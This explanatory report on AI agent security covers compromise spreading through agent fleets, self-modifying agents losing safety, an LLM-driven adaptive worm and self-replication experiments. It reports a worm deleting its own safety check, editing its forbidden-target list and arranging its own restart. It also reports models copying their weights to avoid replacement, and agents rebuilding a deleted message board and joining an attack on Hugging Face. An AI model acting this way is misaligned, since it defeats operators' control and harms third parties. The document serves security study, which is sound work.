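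The Anthropic and EPFL experiments also made spreading easier than it usually is. Agents had ten or more turns to talk, could edit their own system prompts, and often had no other task. Giving them a coding task reduced the spread, mainly because compromised agents worked on the code and didn't pass the text on. When the researchers built a local copy of the agent network Moltbook, the same breeding method failed to produce a text that spread through posts. They got moderate spread on Gemini 3 Flash only by adding a conventional program that overwrote the agent's files. On the real Moltbook, they found several attempts to spread text this way but no evidence of a very successful one.

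### When an outbreak takes off

Whether a compromise spreads from one agent to thousands depends on the branching number, the average number of other agents that each compromised agent compromises early in an outbreak. If an agent contacts *c* others on average while it is compromised, and compromises each with probability *q*, the branching number is *cq*. Finding and cleaning compromised agents sooner lowers *c*.

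If each compromised agent has *c* contacts and compromises each one with probability *q*, a single compromised agent leads to an expected *cq* new compromises in the first round, (*cq*)² in the second, and so on. When *cq* is below 1, the expected number falls each round, and the average total, including the first agent, is 1/(1 − *cq*). With six contacts and a transmission probability of 0.15, *cq* is 0.9 and the average total is ten agents, or 0.1% of a fleet of 10,000.

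If *cq* is above 1, the outbreak can grow until it runs short of new agents. Nagaraj and Lee give its final size for a large fleet whose contacts form at random. Let *N* be the number of agents and *S* the share that a large outbreak reaches. For any given agent, each other agent has a probability *c*/*N* of being its contact, *S* of being compromised, and *q* of passing the compromise on. The chance that all three hold is *cqS*/*N*. The given agent escapes all the others with probability (1 − *cqS*/*N*)^*N*, which approaches exp(−*cqS*) as the fleet grows. Since the agents that escape make up a share 1 − *S*,

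*S* = 1 − exp(−*cqS*)

*S* = 0 always solves this equation, and a positive solution exists only when *cq* exceeds 1. With six contacts and a transmission probability of 0.3, *cq* is 1.8 and *S* is about 0.73, so a large outbreak reaches about 7,300 of the 10,000 agents. Halving the transmission probability lowers *cq* to 0.9, which prevents a large outbreak.

| Transmission probability, with six contacts | Branching number | Share of the fleet in a large outbreak |
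|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 0.9 | No large outbreak |
| 0.17 | 1.02 | 4% |
| 0.20 | 1.2 | 31% |
| 0.30 | 1.8 | 73% |
| 0.55 | 3.3 | 96% |

The rows for 0.17 and 0.55 use the rates that Papadopoulos and colleagues measured for ordinary files and for files loaded into the system prompt. If those rates applied to a fleet with six contacts per agent, spread through ordinary files would cause a minor outbreak, while spread through system prompt files would reach almost every agent. Real rates are probably lower, since the researchers optimized their texts to spread. Agents that pass on an instruction without carrying it out also count towards the branching number. In the AgentWorm test that blocked harmful commands, 70% of agents passed the instruction on, so five contacts per agent would give a branching number of 3.5 with no visible damage.

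A branching number above 1 doesn't guarantee a large outbreak, because the first few compromised agents may not compromise any others. In this model, the chance that one randomly chosen agent starts a large outbreak is also *S*. At a branching number of 1.8, about 27% of attempts that start with one agent therefore die out early. An attacker who starts with three agents in different parts of the fleet succeeds about 98% of the time.

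A common shock can compromise many agents at once, and each can then spread the compromise to others. Suppose a poisoned file compromises 100 agents in a fleet of 10,000 with a branching number of 0.9. No self-sustaining outbreak follows, but contagion still raises the total to about 730 compromised agents. Keeping the branching number below the threshold therefore protects a fleet well against a single compromised agent, but much less well against a shock that compromises many.

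### Two classes that sustain an outbreak together

An operator can measure a branching number below 1 among its own agents and still have a growing outbreak if those agents exchange text with another group. Matsuoka illustrates this with invented figures for networked agents, which write to shared channels and files, and more isolated agents, which use some of what the networked ones produce.

| Compromised agent | Networked agents it compromises | Isolated agents it compromises |
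|---|---|---|
| Networked | 0.75 | 0.40 |
| Isolated | 0.55 | 0.45 |

Neither class can sustain an outbreak alone, because a networked agent compromises an average of only 0.75 other networked agents, and an isolated agent only 0.45 other isolated agents. But each networked agent also compromises an average of 0.40 isolated agents. Each of these starts a chain within its own class that averages 1/(1 − 0.45), or 1.82, agents, including the first. Every agent in that chain compromises an average of 0.55 networked agents, so spread through isolated agents adds 0.40 × 1.82 × 0.55, or 0.40, networked agents. Together with the 0.75 it compromises directly, each networked agent leads to an average of 1.15 new ones, so the outbreak grows.

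The growth per round for both classes together is the largest eigenvalue of the table, which is the larger solution of

*λ*² − 1.20*λ* + 0.1175 = 0

This gives 1.092, so the number of new compromises per round doubles about every eight rounds. An operator could mistake an outbreak this slow for a few unrelated incidents.

Matsuoka then supposes that the operator isolates messages, quarantines imported files, prevents changes to agents' configuration and removes compromised agents sooner. This reduces all four figures, to 0.35 and 0.08 in the top row and 0.10 and 0.12 in the bottom row, and growth per round falls to 0.381. A much smaller change would also have stopped the outbreak. Halving only the 0.40 to 0.20 reduces growth per round to 0.964, which is below 1.

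The two classes could also be the fleets of two companies that exchange documents. If each company tested only its own fleet, both would conclude that their fleets were below the threshold.

### How real fleets differ from the model

The formula assumes that contacts form at random, but agents usually communicate mostly within a team, so many of a compromised agent's attempts reach agents that are already compromised. In the extreme case, the 10,000 agents work in closed teams of seven. Each agent still has six contacts, and the branching number at a transmission probability of 0.3 is still 1.8, but an outbreak that starts with one agent cannot spread beyond that agent's team.

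Contacts are also easy to undercount. Nagaraj and Lee note that a compromised agent can persuade other agents as well as attack them technically, so separating their networks doesn't contain an outbreak if persuasion alone can sustain it. Two agents with no network connection may still read the same support tickets. On a public network, one post can reach thousands of agents. If 2,000 agents read it, even a transmission probability of one in a thousand gives a branching number of 2. But Papadopoulos and colleagues note that an attacker on such a network could flood it with posts instead, which would make a self-spreading text less useful.

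Transmission can also weaken as it spreads. *Thought Virus* (2026) found that a bias planted in one agent weakened as it passed through six agents but didn't disappear. Even a modest decline can keep an outbreak small. If the branching number starts at 1.8 and falls by a fifth at every step, the average outbreak ends after about 15 agents. If it stayed at 1.8, the outbreak would have a good chance of reaching most of the fleet.

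A text can keep spreading after it has lost its original meaning. In one chain in *Mind Viruses*, a text about American dominance gradually turned into a note about the computers that the agents ran on, and agents kept passing it on. Texts that included a request for exact copying kept their content better. In longer runs, Papadopoulos and colleagues found some evidence that texts adapted in ways that helped them spread. A worm that generates new attacks as it spreads could raise the transmission probability further.

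The basic formula also leaves out defenders. Zhang and colleagues include them in a projection for 40,000 OpenClaw agents. The projection assumes that each compromised agent meets five others per round. If owners clean 5% of compromised agents per round, the compromised share settles at 95–97%, depending on the model. If they clean half, it settles at 37–58%.

This projection is too pessimistic about a well-run response because it assumes cleaned agents are as vulnerable as before. If owners make each agent immune when they clean it, the outbreak eventually runs out of agents to infect. A branching number of 1.8 falls below 1 once 44% of the fleet is immune, and one of 3.3 falls below 1 at 70%. The remaining agents are then fairly safe too, because many attempts to spread the instruction end at an immune agent. An effective warning could therefore protect a whole fleet even if some owners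 never install it.

The simple formula greatly underestimates spread when the network has hubs. Suppose 100 of the 10,000 agents are coordinators with 204 contacts each, and the other 9,900 have four each. The average is still six, but 34% of all links lead to a coordinator. An agent reached through a random link has 71 further contacts on average. At a transmission probability of 0.15, the branching number is about 10.7, not the 0.9 given by the simple formula, and a large outbreak reaches about 26% of the fleet.

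Making the 100 coordinators immune would reduce the branching number to 0.3, so the operator should protect them first. Protection is harder when the hub is a shared memory or a group channel, because it runs no model that could be given a warning and it delivers malicious text to hundreds of agents just as it delivers any other text.

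## Systems that modify themselves

A self-modifying system changes its own durable state or code while in use, so an agent that passed every test on Monday can be unsafe by Friday even if nobody has attacked it. Operators usually expect an agent to stay clean after they clean it, or to stay immune after they give it a warning that makes it immune. That is reasonable if the agent changes only when its developer releases an update, but a self-modifying agent may not stay clean or immune.

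### Four levels of self-modification

*Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) divides a self-modifying agent into four parts that can change: its model, memory, tools and workflow (the sequence of steps it follows). *Cumulative and Audited Guardrail Tool Evolution for LLM Agent Safety* (2026) uses the same division. These parts correspond roughly to the levels in the table.

| Level | Example of a change | How an inspector can check it |
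|---|---|---|
| Memory | A service agent notes which replies earned high ratings | By reading it, though there is a lot of it and it changes constantly |
| Configuration and skills | A coding agent writes a script for unpacking archives and keeps it | By reading it and running ordinary security scanners |
| Program code | An agent adds a step to its harness that picks the best of three answers | By reading and testing it, though side effects are easy to miss |
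| Weights | A model trains on problems it has set itself | Mainly by testing the model's behaviour, because the numbers mean little to a reader |

Shao and colleagues write self-modification as a rule that the agent applies after each task:

*θ*′ = *f*(*θ*, *τ*, *r*)

Here *θ* is the agent's current state at all four levels, *τ* is the record of what it did, *r* is the feedback it received, and *θ*′ is its new state. The next task starts from *θ*′, so after 1,000 tasks the agent's behaviour can depend on anything it has done or read, including text and feedback from outsiders. Two agents installed from the same release can therefore differ within a day.

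Saving a note takes almost no computing power, and many agents do it frequently. Retraining weights takes far more, and an agent that uses a hosted model normally can't do it because the provider holds the weights.

### Distribution and self-replication are separate properties

A system is distributed if its parts run on many machines, and it replicates itself if it sets up further working copies. Neither requires the system to modify itself. A provider can serve one fixed model from 20 data centres, while a coding agent that rewrites its own notes may run on only one laptop. WannaCry, a worm that encrypted hundreds of thousands of computers in 2017, copied itself but always used the same exploits. According to *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026), patching the flaws that such a worm exploits is enough to stop it.

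A system with all three properties is much harder to manage. Suppose the company's 10,000 agents each run their own model on their own machine, rewrite their own skills, and start new copies when there is more work. The company has no central server to switch off, no fixed list of agents to check, and no guarantee that any two are alike. New copies inherit their parent's state. If 100 agents carry a hidden instruction and every agent makes one copy of itself, 200 agents will then carry it, even though no agent has attacked another.

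### No approved copy to compare against

An operator can check an ordinary fleet of agents by comparing hashes, which are short codes computed from a file's contents. If the hash of an agent's program differs from that of the approved release, the program has changed and the operator can investigate. In a self-modifying fleet, every agent fails this test within hours, so a failure no longer shows which agents to investigate.

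The operator then has to judge whether each change is legitimate. Suppose each of the 10,000 agents saves 20 legitimate changes a day, and an automated check wrongly flags one in 1,000 of them. Staff then have 200 false alarms to review each day. At ten minutes each, the reviews take about 33 hours of staff time, and staff can easily miss a malicious change among the false alarms.

A partial substitute is to keep the original copy of an agent and a record of every later change, so that an inspector can reconstruct how the agent reached its present state. Something outside the agent has to write this record, because an agent that can edit its own code may also be able to edit its own logs. Even a complete record shows only what changed, and the harm may not be visible in any single entry.

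### Agents that become less safe without an attacker

Shao and colleagues tested whether ordinary self-improvement makes agents less safe. In one experiment, they used SE-Agent, a coding agent that condenses its past work into strategies for later tasks. It ran on Qwen3-Coder-480B and repaired software bugs for three rounds. The researchers then asked it for harmful code, with its new strategies in the prompt. In a second experiment, an optimiser called AFlow improved a coding workflow over 20 rounds. Afterwards, the researchers tried to reverse the damage by instructing SE-Agent to treat its memories as references, not rules, and the workflow to pay attention to safety when combining answers.

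| Harmful coding requests | Before | After self-modification | With the added instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| SE-Agent refused | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% |
| SE-Agent produced harmful code | 0.6% | 20.6% | 13.1% |
| AFlow's workflow refused | 36.3% | 5.6% | 13.1% |
| AFlow's workflow produced harmful code | 54.4% | 83.1% | 77.5% |

SE-Agent's refusal rate fell by 45 percentage points, but its rate of harmful output rose by only 20, so many of the requests it stopped refusing still didn't produce working harmful code. Part of the change may come from the longer prompt rather than the strategies' content.

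AFlow optimised the workflow only for coding performance. The resulting workflow generated three answers and picked the best, which looked harmless, but it tended to pick the most detailed answer. For a harmful request, that was often the most dangerous one. A score that also rewarded refusing harmful requests might have prevented much of the loss of safety.

Changes to weights had a similar effect. In Absolute-Zero training, a model generates coding problems and trains on its attempts to solve them. Shao and colleagues found that every model they tested became less safe after this training, and that this can happen even when the training data contain nothing explicitly harmful. Safety training afterwards raised one model's share of safe answers from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below its original level.

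The decline from retraining was gradual, but a memory can change an agent's behaviour suddenly. A simulated customer-service agent behaved steadily for about 50 rounds, then granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating, and concluded that refunds please customers. By round 60 its safety had collapsed. A monthly safety test would probably catch the slow decline but could miss a sudden one for weeks.

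Agents that collect their own tools can install malware. Shao and colleagues made 371 samples by hiding malicious code in copies of eight popular software projects, then asked agents to turn the samples into tools. The most cautious model refused only 7% of the time, but it refused 69% of the time when its instructions told it to check for safety first.

All these models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better, but the underlying problem remains. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) tests for the same drift in memory and tools, and attributes it to agents saving the interactions that earned good feedback, then retrieving them when a new task looks similar.

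### Compromise as learned behaviour

An attacker could cause this drift on purpose. Someone posing as several satisfied customers could teach a service agent to grant refunds without instructing it to. A search for malicious text would miss the attack because the records would contain only polite conversations and good ratings.

*Zombie Agents* (2026) studies a related attack, in which an agent saves an outsider's instruction in its long-term memory, where it persists across sessions. The agent keeps doing its normal work, so its users have no reason to suspect anything. Many planted instructions would soon lose their effect because agents regularly drop old text and retrieve only the memories that seem relevant, but this attack is designed to survive that filtering.

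Learned behaviour is harder to remove than a saved instruction because it may not exist as a separate piece of text. If an agent has condensed a malicious message into a general strategy, deleting the message leaves the strategy in place. If the agent has trained on the message, the effect is spread across its weights. Restoring an earlier, unaffected version solves either problem, but it also removes everything useful the agent has learned since, and the operator has to know which version was unaffected.

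If the 10,000 agents share a memory, one successful deception can affect them all, which makes the shared memory a point of control. When each agent has its own memory instead, an attacker has to mislead them one at a time or find a way to make a false lesson spread.

### Patches and exploits that fit only some variants

Programmers write a patch for a particular version of a program and test it on that version. An agent that has rewritten the relevant code may be unable to install the patch, or may install it and break. It may also undo a patch that interferes with a task.

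Suppose an urgent patch works on 95% of the 10,000 agents and fails on the other 500. That leaves far more agents immune than the 44% needed to stop an outbreak with a branching number of 1.8. But an attacker who controls the gateway can try all 10,000 agents and find the 500. Those 500 may also be close together in the network, because copies of one parent share the change that broke the patch and may work as a team. The compromise can then still spread among them.

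Variation also hinders the attacker. If an exploit made for one agent works on only a share *t* of the variants it reaches, the branching number falls from *cq* to *cqt*. A branching number of 1.8 would drop below 1 if *t* were less than about 0.56.

Self-modification may not produce enough variety to stop an outbreak. Chang and colleagues found that reliable jailbreaks transferred at a rate of 75% between models with the same base model and 59% between models that shared neither base model nor data. If *t* matched those rates, the branching number would be 1.35 or 1.06, so an outbreak could still grow. Agents that change only their memory or skills keep exactly the same weights, which probably makes *t* even higher for attacks on the model. They may also become more alike, because agents with similar customers and feedback are likely to learn the same lessons.

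Some variants will lose a safeguard that the original had. As with independent device faults, this produces a steady number of small problems instead of a rare failure of the whole fleet. That is usually an improvement, unless one of the weakened agents holds credentials that give access to the others.

### The adaptive worm

Variation protects a fleet less if the attacker can devise a new exploit for each system. Guan and colleagues, mostly at the University of Toronto and the Vector Institute, built a worm that does this. The worm uses an openly available language model to analyze each machine, plan an attack, and revise the plan if the attack fails. The model dates from 2025 and fits on a single accelerator with 80 gigabytes of memory. The researchers didn't retrain it, and most of the worm's ability came from a harness that gave the model the right information at each step.

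They released the worm 15 times into an isolated network of 33 virtual machines. The network included Linux and Windows computers and simulated devices such as cameras, and each machine had at least one deliberate weakness. Each run lasted seven days without human help.

| Result after seven days | Average per run |
|---|---|
| Weaknesses correctly identified | 31.3 |
| Hosts exploited, with administrator access | 23.1 of 33 |
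| Hosts to which the worm copied itself | 20.4 of 33 |

Guan and colleagues describe the 23.1 exploited hosts as 73.8% of the network, but that percentage matches 23.1 divided by the 31.3 weaknesses identified. The exploited hosts were 70% of the network's 33 hosts.

Only 44% of individual attacks gained administrator access. Most failures occurred because the model had chosen a sensible method but written faulty code. The worm's many copies made up for this, since one could try again where another had failed. When given published information about weaknesses that became public after the model's training had ended, the worm exploited them in 41 of 67 attempts.

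Every machine on the network was vulnerable and could reach every other, and none ran antivirus or other active defences. The worm did nothing to avoid detection. The results therefore show that it can adapt to many kinds of machine, but not how far it would spread in a well-defended company. It took about five days to reach half the network because each target required hundreds of calls to the model. Variation between machines didn't stop the worm, but it did give defenders time.

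Guan and colleagues designed the worm to run its model on captured machines, but the 15 main runs didn't test this. They had only 30 accelerators, so the copies in all 15 runs shared one pool of models outside the target networks. In a separate test, they gave the worm administrator access to machines with accelerators and asked it to set up a model. It succeeded in 22 of 32 attempts (68.8%). Five of the 33 hosts represented machines with accelerators. If the worm exploited 70% of those and set up a model on 68.8% of the exploited machines, an average run would have had two or three captured machines running models. That is close to the shared pool's two accelerators per run, so a worm relying only on captured machines could plausibly have achieved the main results, although its early spread would probably have been slower.

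The shared pool also makes the runs a limited test of the worm's resilience. In the main runs, each copy passed its requests back through its parents to the machine where the outbreak had started, and from there to a single load balancer. Disconnecting that first machine would presumably have stopped every copy from reasoning. Guan and colleagues nevertheless write that the worm has no single point of failure, because its copies can switch to another captured machine if one goes down.

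In the earlier example, separate defences protected the company's agents because each break-in cost far more than one agent was worth. A worm that runs on its victims' hardware could change this, because after its launch, tailoring an attack to one more machine costs its author almost nothing. Small and unusual fleets would then lose some of the protection they get from not being worth attacking.

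### How the worm edited its own code

The worm modified itself several times, although Guan and colleagues hadn't asked it to. It removed its next target from a list of addresses it was not allowed to attack. In other cases, a new copy failed to start because a safety check wrongly identified it as being outside the laboratory. The parent copy found the check, deleted it and tried again. Twice, the worm set up a machine to restart it if someone stopped it.

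The researchers expected that software inside the virtual machines might fail to contain the worm, so they enforced the limits they relied on from the hypervisor, the program that runs the virtual machines. The worm could not reach the hypervisor, and it never escaped. The researchers also didn't trust the worm's logs, so after each run a separate program logged in to every host and looked for evidence of a compromise.

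One accident shows how difficult it is to remove every copy. The researchers had mistakenly packaged the test network's administrator passwords with the worm's code. The worm found them, its copies shared them, and it spread much faster than usual. The passwords were a point of control in an otherwise varied network, so the worm no longer needed to devise a different attack for each machine. After 80 hours the researchers shut the copies down by hand but missed one, which still had the passwords and spread through the network again. They left this run out of the averages.

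### Laboratory evidence of self-replication

The worm's harness included ready-made tools for copying itself. Other studies have tested whether models can do the copying on their own. Researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai reported in *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line* (2024) that two models succeeded in more than half of their trials. In case studies, a model also created a chain of copies and copied itself to avoid being shut down. The Fudan group's *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025) found that 11 of 32 systems could copy themselves. Some used models with 14 billion parameters, small enough to run on a personal computer.

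The Fudan systems already had access to the place where the copy would go. In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) instead told each model to break into a server with one simple weakness and no defences, then install a working model and harness there. The table leaves out runs in which the model refused.

| Model doing the hacking | Release date | Working copies |
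|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 2 of 36 runs (6%) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 6 of 37 (16%) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 29 of 36 (81%) |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 0 of 47 |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 12 of 36 (33%) |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Not given | 16 of 48 (33%) |

The Claude and GPT models installed a Qwen model instead of copying themselves, because their own weights stay in their providers' data centres. Only the open models copied their own weights. A hosted model would first have to obtain its weights, which this experiment didn't test.

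Refusals considerably reduce how often some models succeed. GPT-5.4 refused in 46 of 82 runs, so it produced a working copy in only 15% of all runs. Refusals offer some protection while a provider controls the model, but much less when the model is open, because an attacker can rephrase the request or retrain the model to comply.

Copies could also make further copies. Air and colleagues gave Qwen3.6-27B one prompt on a machine in Canada. It broke into a server in the United States, installed itself there and started the new copy, which did the same to a server in Finland. The copy in Finland then reached a server in India. The researchers stopped this single demonstration there, after two hours and 41 minutes. In a comparable test with the larger Qwen3.5-122B, only 2 of 32 runs produced a working copy, so without repeated attempts most such chains would have ended early.

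### The October 2026 hijacking case

Criminals have begun to use AI agents in real attacks, with people setting the goals. On 21 October 2026 the security company Symantec described an agent that looks for other people's AI models and uses them to plan break-ins. Symantec had set up a honeypot, a decoy that resembled an unprotected AI service. Markovic (2026) reports in *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense* that the agent's operators mistook the decoy for a working model that summer and sent it their complete instructions.

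The agent's instructions listed about 74 tools and allowed up to 100,000 actions without human approval. According to *Symantec Uncovers AI Agent Hijacking Models for Autonomous Attacks* (Poireault, 2026), the agent was to find targets, steal credentials, install cryptocurrency-mining software and reinfect already compromised systems. The owner of the hijacked model pays for the computing. The operators stay anonymous, and if the provider bans the account being used, it bans the victim's account rather than theirs.

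The agent searches for model servers, test systems and gateways that anyone on the internet can reach. Most accept requests in the same format, so one scanner can find them. A gateway such as LiteLLM is particularly valuable because it holds credentials for several providers.

The honeypot never ran the agent's tools, so the instructions show what the operators wanted the agent to do but not whether it succeeded. The honeypot logged more than 127,000 requests, but Markovic notes that most were other probing, such as attempts to use stolen keys. Symantec found no new techniques in the instructions. Nothing in the published accounts shows the agent rewriting itself or copying a model's weights, so it is an example of human-directed automation rather than an AI system spreading on its own initiative.

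There had been earlier cases. Zenity's *Bring your own agent* describes three operators who used the security firm's decoy servers to run hacking tools and similar agents between March and May 2026. Sysdig, another security firm, saw an attacker do the same on 12 June. Sysdig cites a count of about 175,000 publicly exposed servers running Ollama, a program for hosting models on one's own machines. With that many to choose from, an attacker who loses one model can quickly find another, which gives the attack better redundancy than many of the fleets it targets.

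### What agents have done without being told

People gave the adaptive worm and the Symantec agent their goals. The worm edited its own code without being prompted, but it did so to reach a goal its makers had set. There is less evidence of agents deciding for themselves to spread.

Air and colleagues measured only whether models can copy themselves, but they cite two studies of whether models try to without being told. Zhang and colleagues (2025), a different team from the one behind AgentWorm, found that more than half of the models they tested attempted to replicate under operational pressure when they had access to a cluster of machines. Meinke and colleagues (2024) found that models sometimes tried to copy their weights to another server after learning that they would be replaced. In both studies, the researchers created situations that gave the models a reason to copy themselves, so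 the results don't show how often this would happen in ordinary use.

A clearer case of unprompted behaviour occurred at OpenAI in 2026, though it involved coordination, not self-replication. The investigators METR and Redwood Research, cited in PBS's *AI agents are hacking systems without any input from humans*, found that about 1,200 agents began communicating on a message board. They sent 70,000 messages in one week and started taking on each other's tasks. About 700 of them were involved in an attack on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models.

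Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026) reports that OpenAI's staff had already deleted the board once, without knowing it existed, while dealing with a server outage. Within two days the agents had found another way to communicate and were coordinating more aggressively than before. The board held information that outlasted any one agent's session, but it was not part of any agent's memory or code. An operator who inspected or reset each agent individually could have left it untouched.

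## Are central or distributed systems safer?

A worm with copies on many captured machines is hard to switch off, and some designers want the same resilience for legitimate AI systems. They propose spreading AI over many machines and owners, so that one failure or breach can't affect everyone. Others reply that this gives up a central provider's expert staff and quick repairs. The two sides often misunderstand each other, because "distributed" can describe where the computation happens, who can change the system, or whether its parts differ.

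### Three meanings of "distributed"

| System | Where it runs | Who can change it | Do its parts differ? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One hosted model in 20 data centres | Many places | One provider | No |
| A robotaxi fleet | In every car | One company | No |
| Self-hosted copies of one popular model | On each owner's machine | Each owner | Hardly |
| A fleet split between two hosted models | Two providers' data centres | The operator and both providers | Yes, in two versions |

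Running a system in many places protects it against fires and power cuts. Dividing control prevents anyone from commanding the whole system with a single credential or update. Variety among its components limits how much of the system one exploit or defect can affect. The robotaxis do all their driving on board, but an attacker with access to the company's update channel could still command every car.

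Owners who run a model themselves may also have less control than they think. Ollama and the similar LM Studio both depend on the open-source program llama.cpp to run models. Lee, Li and Widder (2026), in *Open at the Edge, Captured at the Center*, studied 7,681 changes to llama.cpp. Individual contributors made about 65% of the changes in the project's first quarters but only about 30% by 2026, as companies and the core team took over more of the work. In February 2026 the founding team joined Hugging Face, which also distributes many of the models that llama.cpp runs. Lee and colleagues conclude that moving computation to users' devices doesn't automatically move power there.

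Security depends largely on how updates arrive. If owners decide when to update, a malicious release reaches only those who install it before someone notices. If the program updates itself, the maintainers' release system is a point of control for every machine running the program.

### The case against centralisation

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that widespread reliance on a few models creates single points of failure across healthcare, finance and education. According to Shelby, the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee has named concentration among AI suppliers as one way AI could endanger the financial system. Nagaraj and Lee want to limit shared dependence on any one model before problems occur, because they expect monitoring alone to leave the worst risk in place. *TRUST* (2026), a proposal for decentralised AI services, similarly objects that thousands of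 applications fail together when a major provider goes down.

The argument has three premises: shared components create common shocks, attract attackers and remove independent fallbacks.

The outages of 2025 and 2026 leave little doubt that a shared provider's failure can stop many systems at once, and adding more systems that use the same provider doesn't reduce that risk. But removing the shared provider can make each system much less reliable day to day. SentinelOne's *Silent Brothers*, a 2026 survey of self-hosted models by two security firms, identified about 5,000 servers as both capable and highly available. Their average uptime was 87%, or about 1,140 hours of downtime a year, compared with 44 hours for a provider at 99.5%. The comparison is a little unfair because some owners probably switch their machines off on purpose. If 10,000 agents each relied on its own server of this kind,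 about 1,300 would be down at a typical moment, though almost never all of them. With the hosted provider, an average of only 50 would be down, but all 10,000 would stop at the same time.

The premise about attackers is true but proves less than it seems to. An attack becomes more profitable as it works on more systems, and that number depends on both who runs the systems and how alike they are. If thousands of owners run the same program, one exploit may work on all of them. Separate ownership does make more work for the attacker, who has to reach each machine, but a worm that tailors its own attacks could make that extra work very small.

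The loss of independent fallbacks is the most convincing of the three. Reed and colleagues cite a finding by the UK Parliament's Treasury Committee that the financial sector relies too heavily on a few American technology firms. When most customers use the same few providers, those still running during an outage are unlikely to have room for the work of the failed providers' customers. This is a good reason to keep some independent capacity in reserve, but a much weaker reason for every organisation to run its own models, because a few large providers that shared nothing could also back each other up.

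### The case for centralisation

Companies disagree about who should hold the most capable models. According to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), Anthropic and OpenAI favour closed models, while NVIDIA, Meta and Hugging Face favour publishing the weights. Both camps have money at stake, because Anthropic and OpenAI sell access to hosted models and NVIDIA sells chips to anyone who runs a model. *Towards Democratized Academic LLM Hosting* (2026), based on discussions among Dutch academic institutions, suggests that a central service may be well placed to offer large models to public institutions because it pools capacity and expertise.

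Expert defence by a central provider lowers the average loss only to the extent that it makes a breach less likely. Suppose 10,000 owners each have an independent 10% chance of a breach in a year. About 1,000 will be breached each year, and almost always between 910 and 1,090. If one provider serves all 10,000 and has a 10% chance each year of a breach that affects every owner, the average is the same. If the provider's chance is only 2%, the average falls to 200 a year, but all 10,000 owners are breached at once about every 50 years.

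Central hosting lowers the average loss if the provider is less likely to be breached than a typical owner. This is probably true of most large providers when the owners are households or small firms, but it is less clear when the owner is a big bank. Large providers also attract more attacks because of their size, and even expert ones can be breached, as the theft of Microsoft's signing key showed.

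Central patching has a clearer advantage. Microsoft fixed the flaw in its Entra ID login service for every customer within days of learning about it. Suppose a central operator patches 10,000 agents after one day, while separate owners of another 10,000 patch half of the remaining agents each week. After four weeks, 625 of the separately owned agents are still exposed. Total exposure is about 100,000 agent-days with separate owners and 10,000 with the central operator. The advantage shrinks if the central patch is incomplete, as DJI's first patch for its robot vacuums was.

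A central provider can also monitor every customer's traffic and notice a pattern that no single customer would. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) points out that nobody can do this for models that people download and run themselves. Central monitoring has a mixed record, though. A customer noticed the 2023 mailbox intrusion before Microsoft did. Central monitoring works better when customers can also check the provider's records.

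Finally, a provider can withdraw a faulty model or cancel a stolen credential for everyone within minutes. But anyone who captures this power can cut off a whole fleet. The power also does no good if nobody uses it, as when LiteLLM forgot to cancel a master key.

### SharePoint, July 2025

SharePoint, Microsoft's software for storing and sharing documents, allows a rare comparison between central and distributed systems. Some organisations run it on their own servers, and others use SharePoint Online, which Microsoft hosts.

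In July 2025 attackers exploited flaws that let them run their own code on self-hosted SharePoint servers without logging in. Microsoft's *Disrupting active exploitation of on-premises SharePoint vulnerabilities* (2025) dates the first attempts to 7 July and names two Chinese state groups among the attackers. A third group, also based in China, began using the flaws to spread ransomware on 18 July. Microsoft's *Customer guidance for SharePoint vulnerability CVE-2025-53770* (2025) states that SharePoint Online "is not impacted".

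Eye Security, the Dutch firm that discovered the mass attacks, scanned over 23,000 servers and found more than 400 compromised systems, according to its early findings in *From SOC Alert Triage to SharePoint Mass Exploitation* (2025). Infosecurity Magazine's *US Tops Hit List as 396 SharePoint Systems Compromised Globally* gives the firm's refined count of 396 systems out of 27,000 servers examined by 23 July, or about 1.5%. These systems belonged to at least 145 organisations in 41 countries, though more victims may have come to light later.

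The owners had a lot to do in a short time. Microsoft's regular July update had only partly fixed the flaws, so even owners who had installed it promptly were exposed. Microsoft warned customers on 19 July and released the update for SharePoint 2016 on 21 July. The Record reports that the American cybersecurity agency CISA ordered federal civilian agencies to patch by 21 July. Owners also had to replace their servers' cryptographic keys and restart the web server, because attackers had been stealing the keys and could still use them after the update. Users of the hosted version did not have to do any of this. SMU's *Microsoft SharePoint Vulnerability* (2025), a notice from an American university, opened with "We're OK!" because the university's SharePoint was in the cloud.

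This is good evidence that self-hosting can leave owners with a large burden, but weaker evidence that central hosting is safer in general. Microsoft said the flaws affected only the self-hosted servers, so the case doesn't show how well a central team defends a vulnerable service. The self-hosted servers also weren't very independent. They had separate owners and locations, but they ran the same program and depended on the same company for patches.

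Another incident suggests the opposite, that distributed systems are safer. In 2023, attackers used a stolen Microsoft key to open hosted mailboxes at 22 organisations, but the key presumably wouldn't have worked on a company's own mail server. The SharePoint attacks hit more organisations, but only a small share of those exposed. The attackers with the key could have opened far more mailboxes than they did.

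### 175,000 exposed model servers

The SharePoint owners at least had instructions from Microsoft. Many people who run their own language models have no such support, and SentinelOne's survey gives some idea of the result.

Ollama normally accepts requests only from the computer it runs on, but changing one setting opens it to the internet. Over 293 days of scanning, SentinelOne and its partner Censys found 175,108 exposed servers in 130 countries. Many appeared only briefly, and about 23,000 accounted for most of the activity. About 48% advertised that their models could use tools, such as running code or calling other software, and many of the servers that were always reachable had no login check. At least 201 ran standard instructions that tell the model to ignore safety limits.

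The survey covers only exposed servers, so it shows how many owners made this mistake but not what proportion did. It is better evidence of how hard the mistake is to correct. When Wiz found the open database behind the agent network Moltbook, one company could fix it for every user, whereas nobody can change a setting on 175,000 machines with different owners. A safer default wouldn't help much, because the default was already safe. SentinelOne could not classify the type of network for up to 19% of the servers, which makes it harder to find someone to warn.

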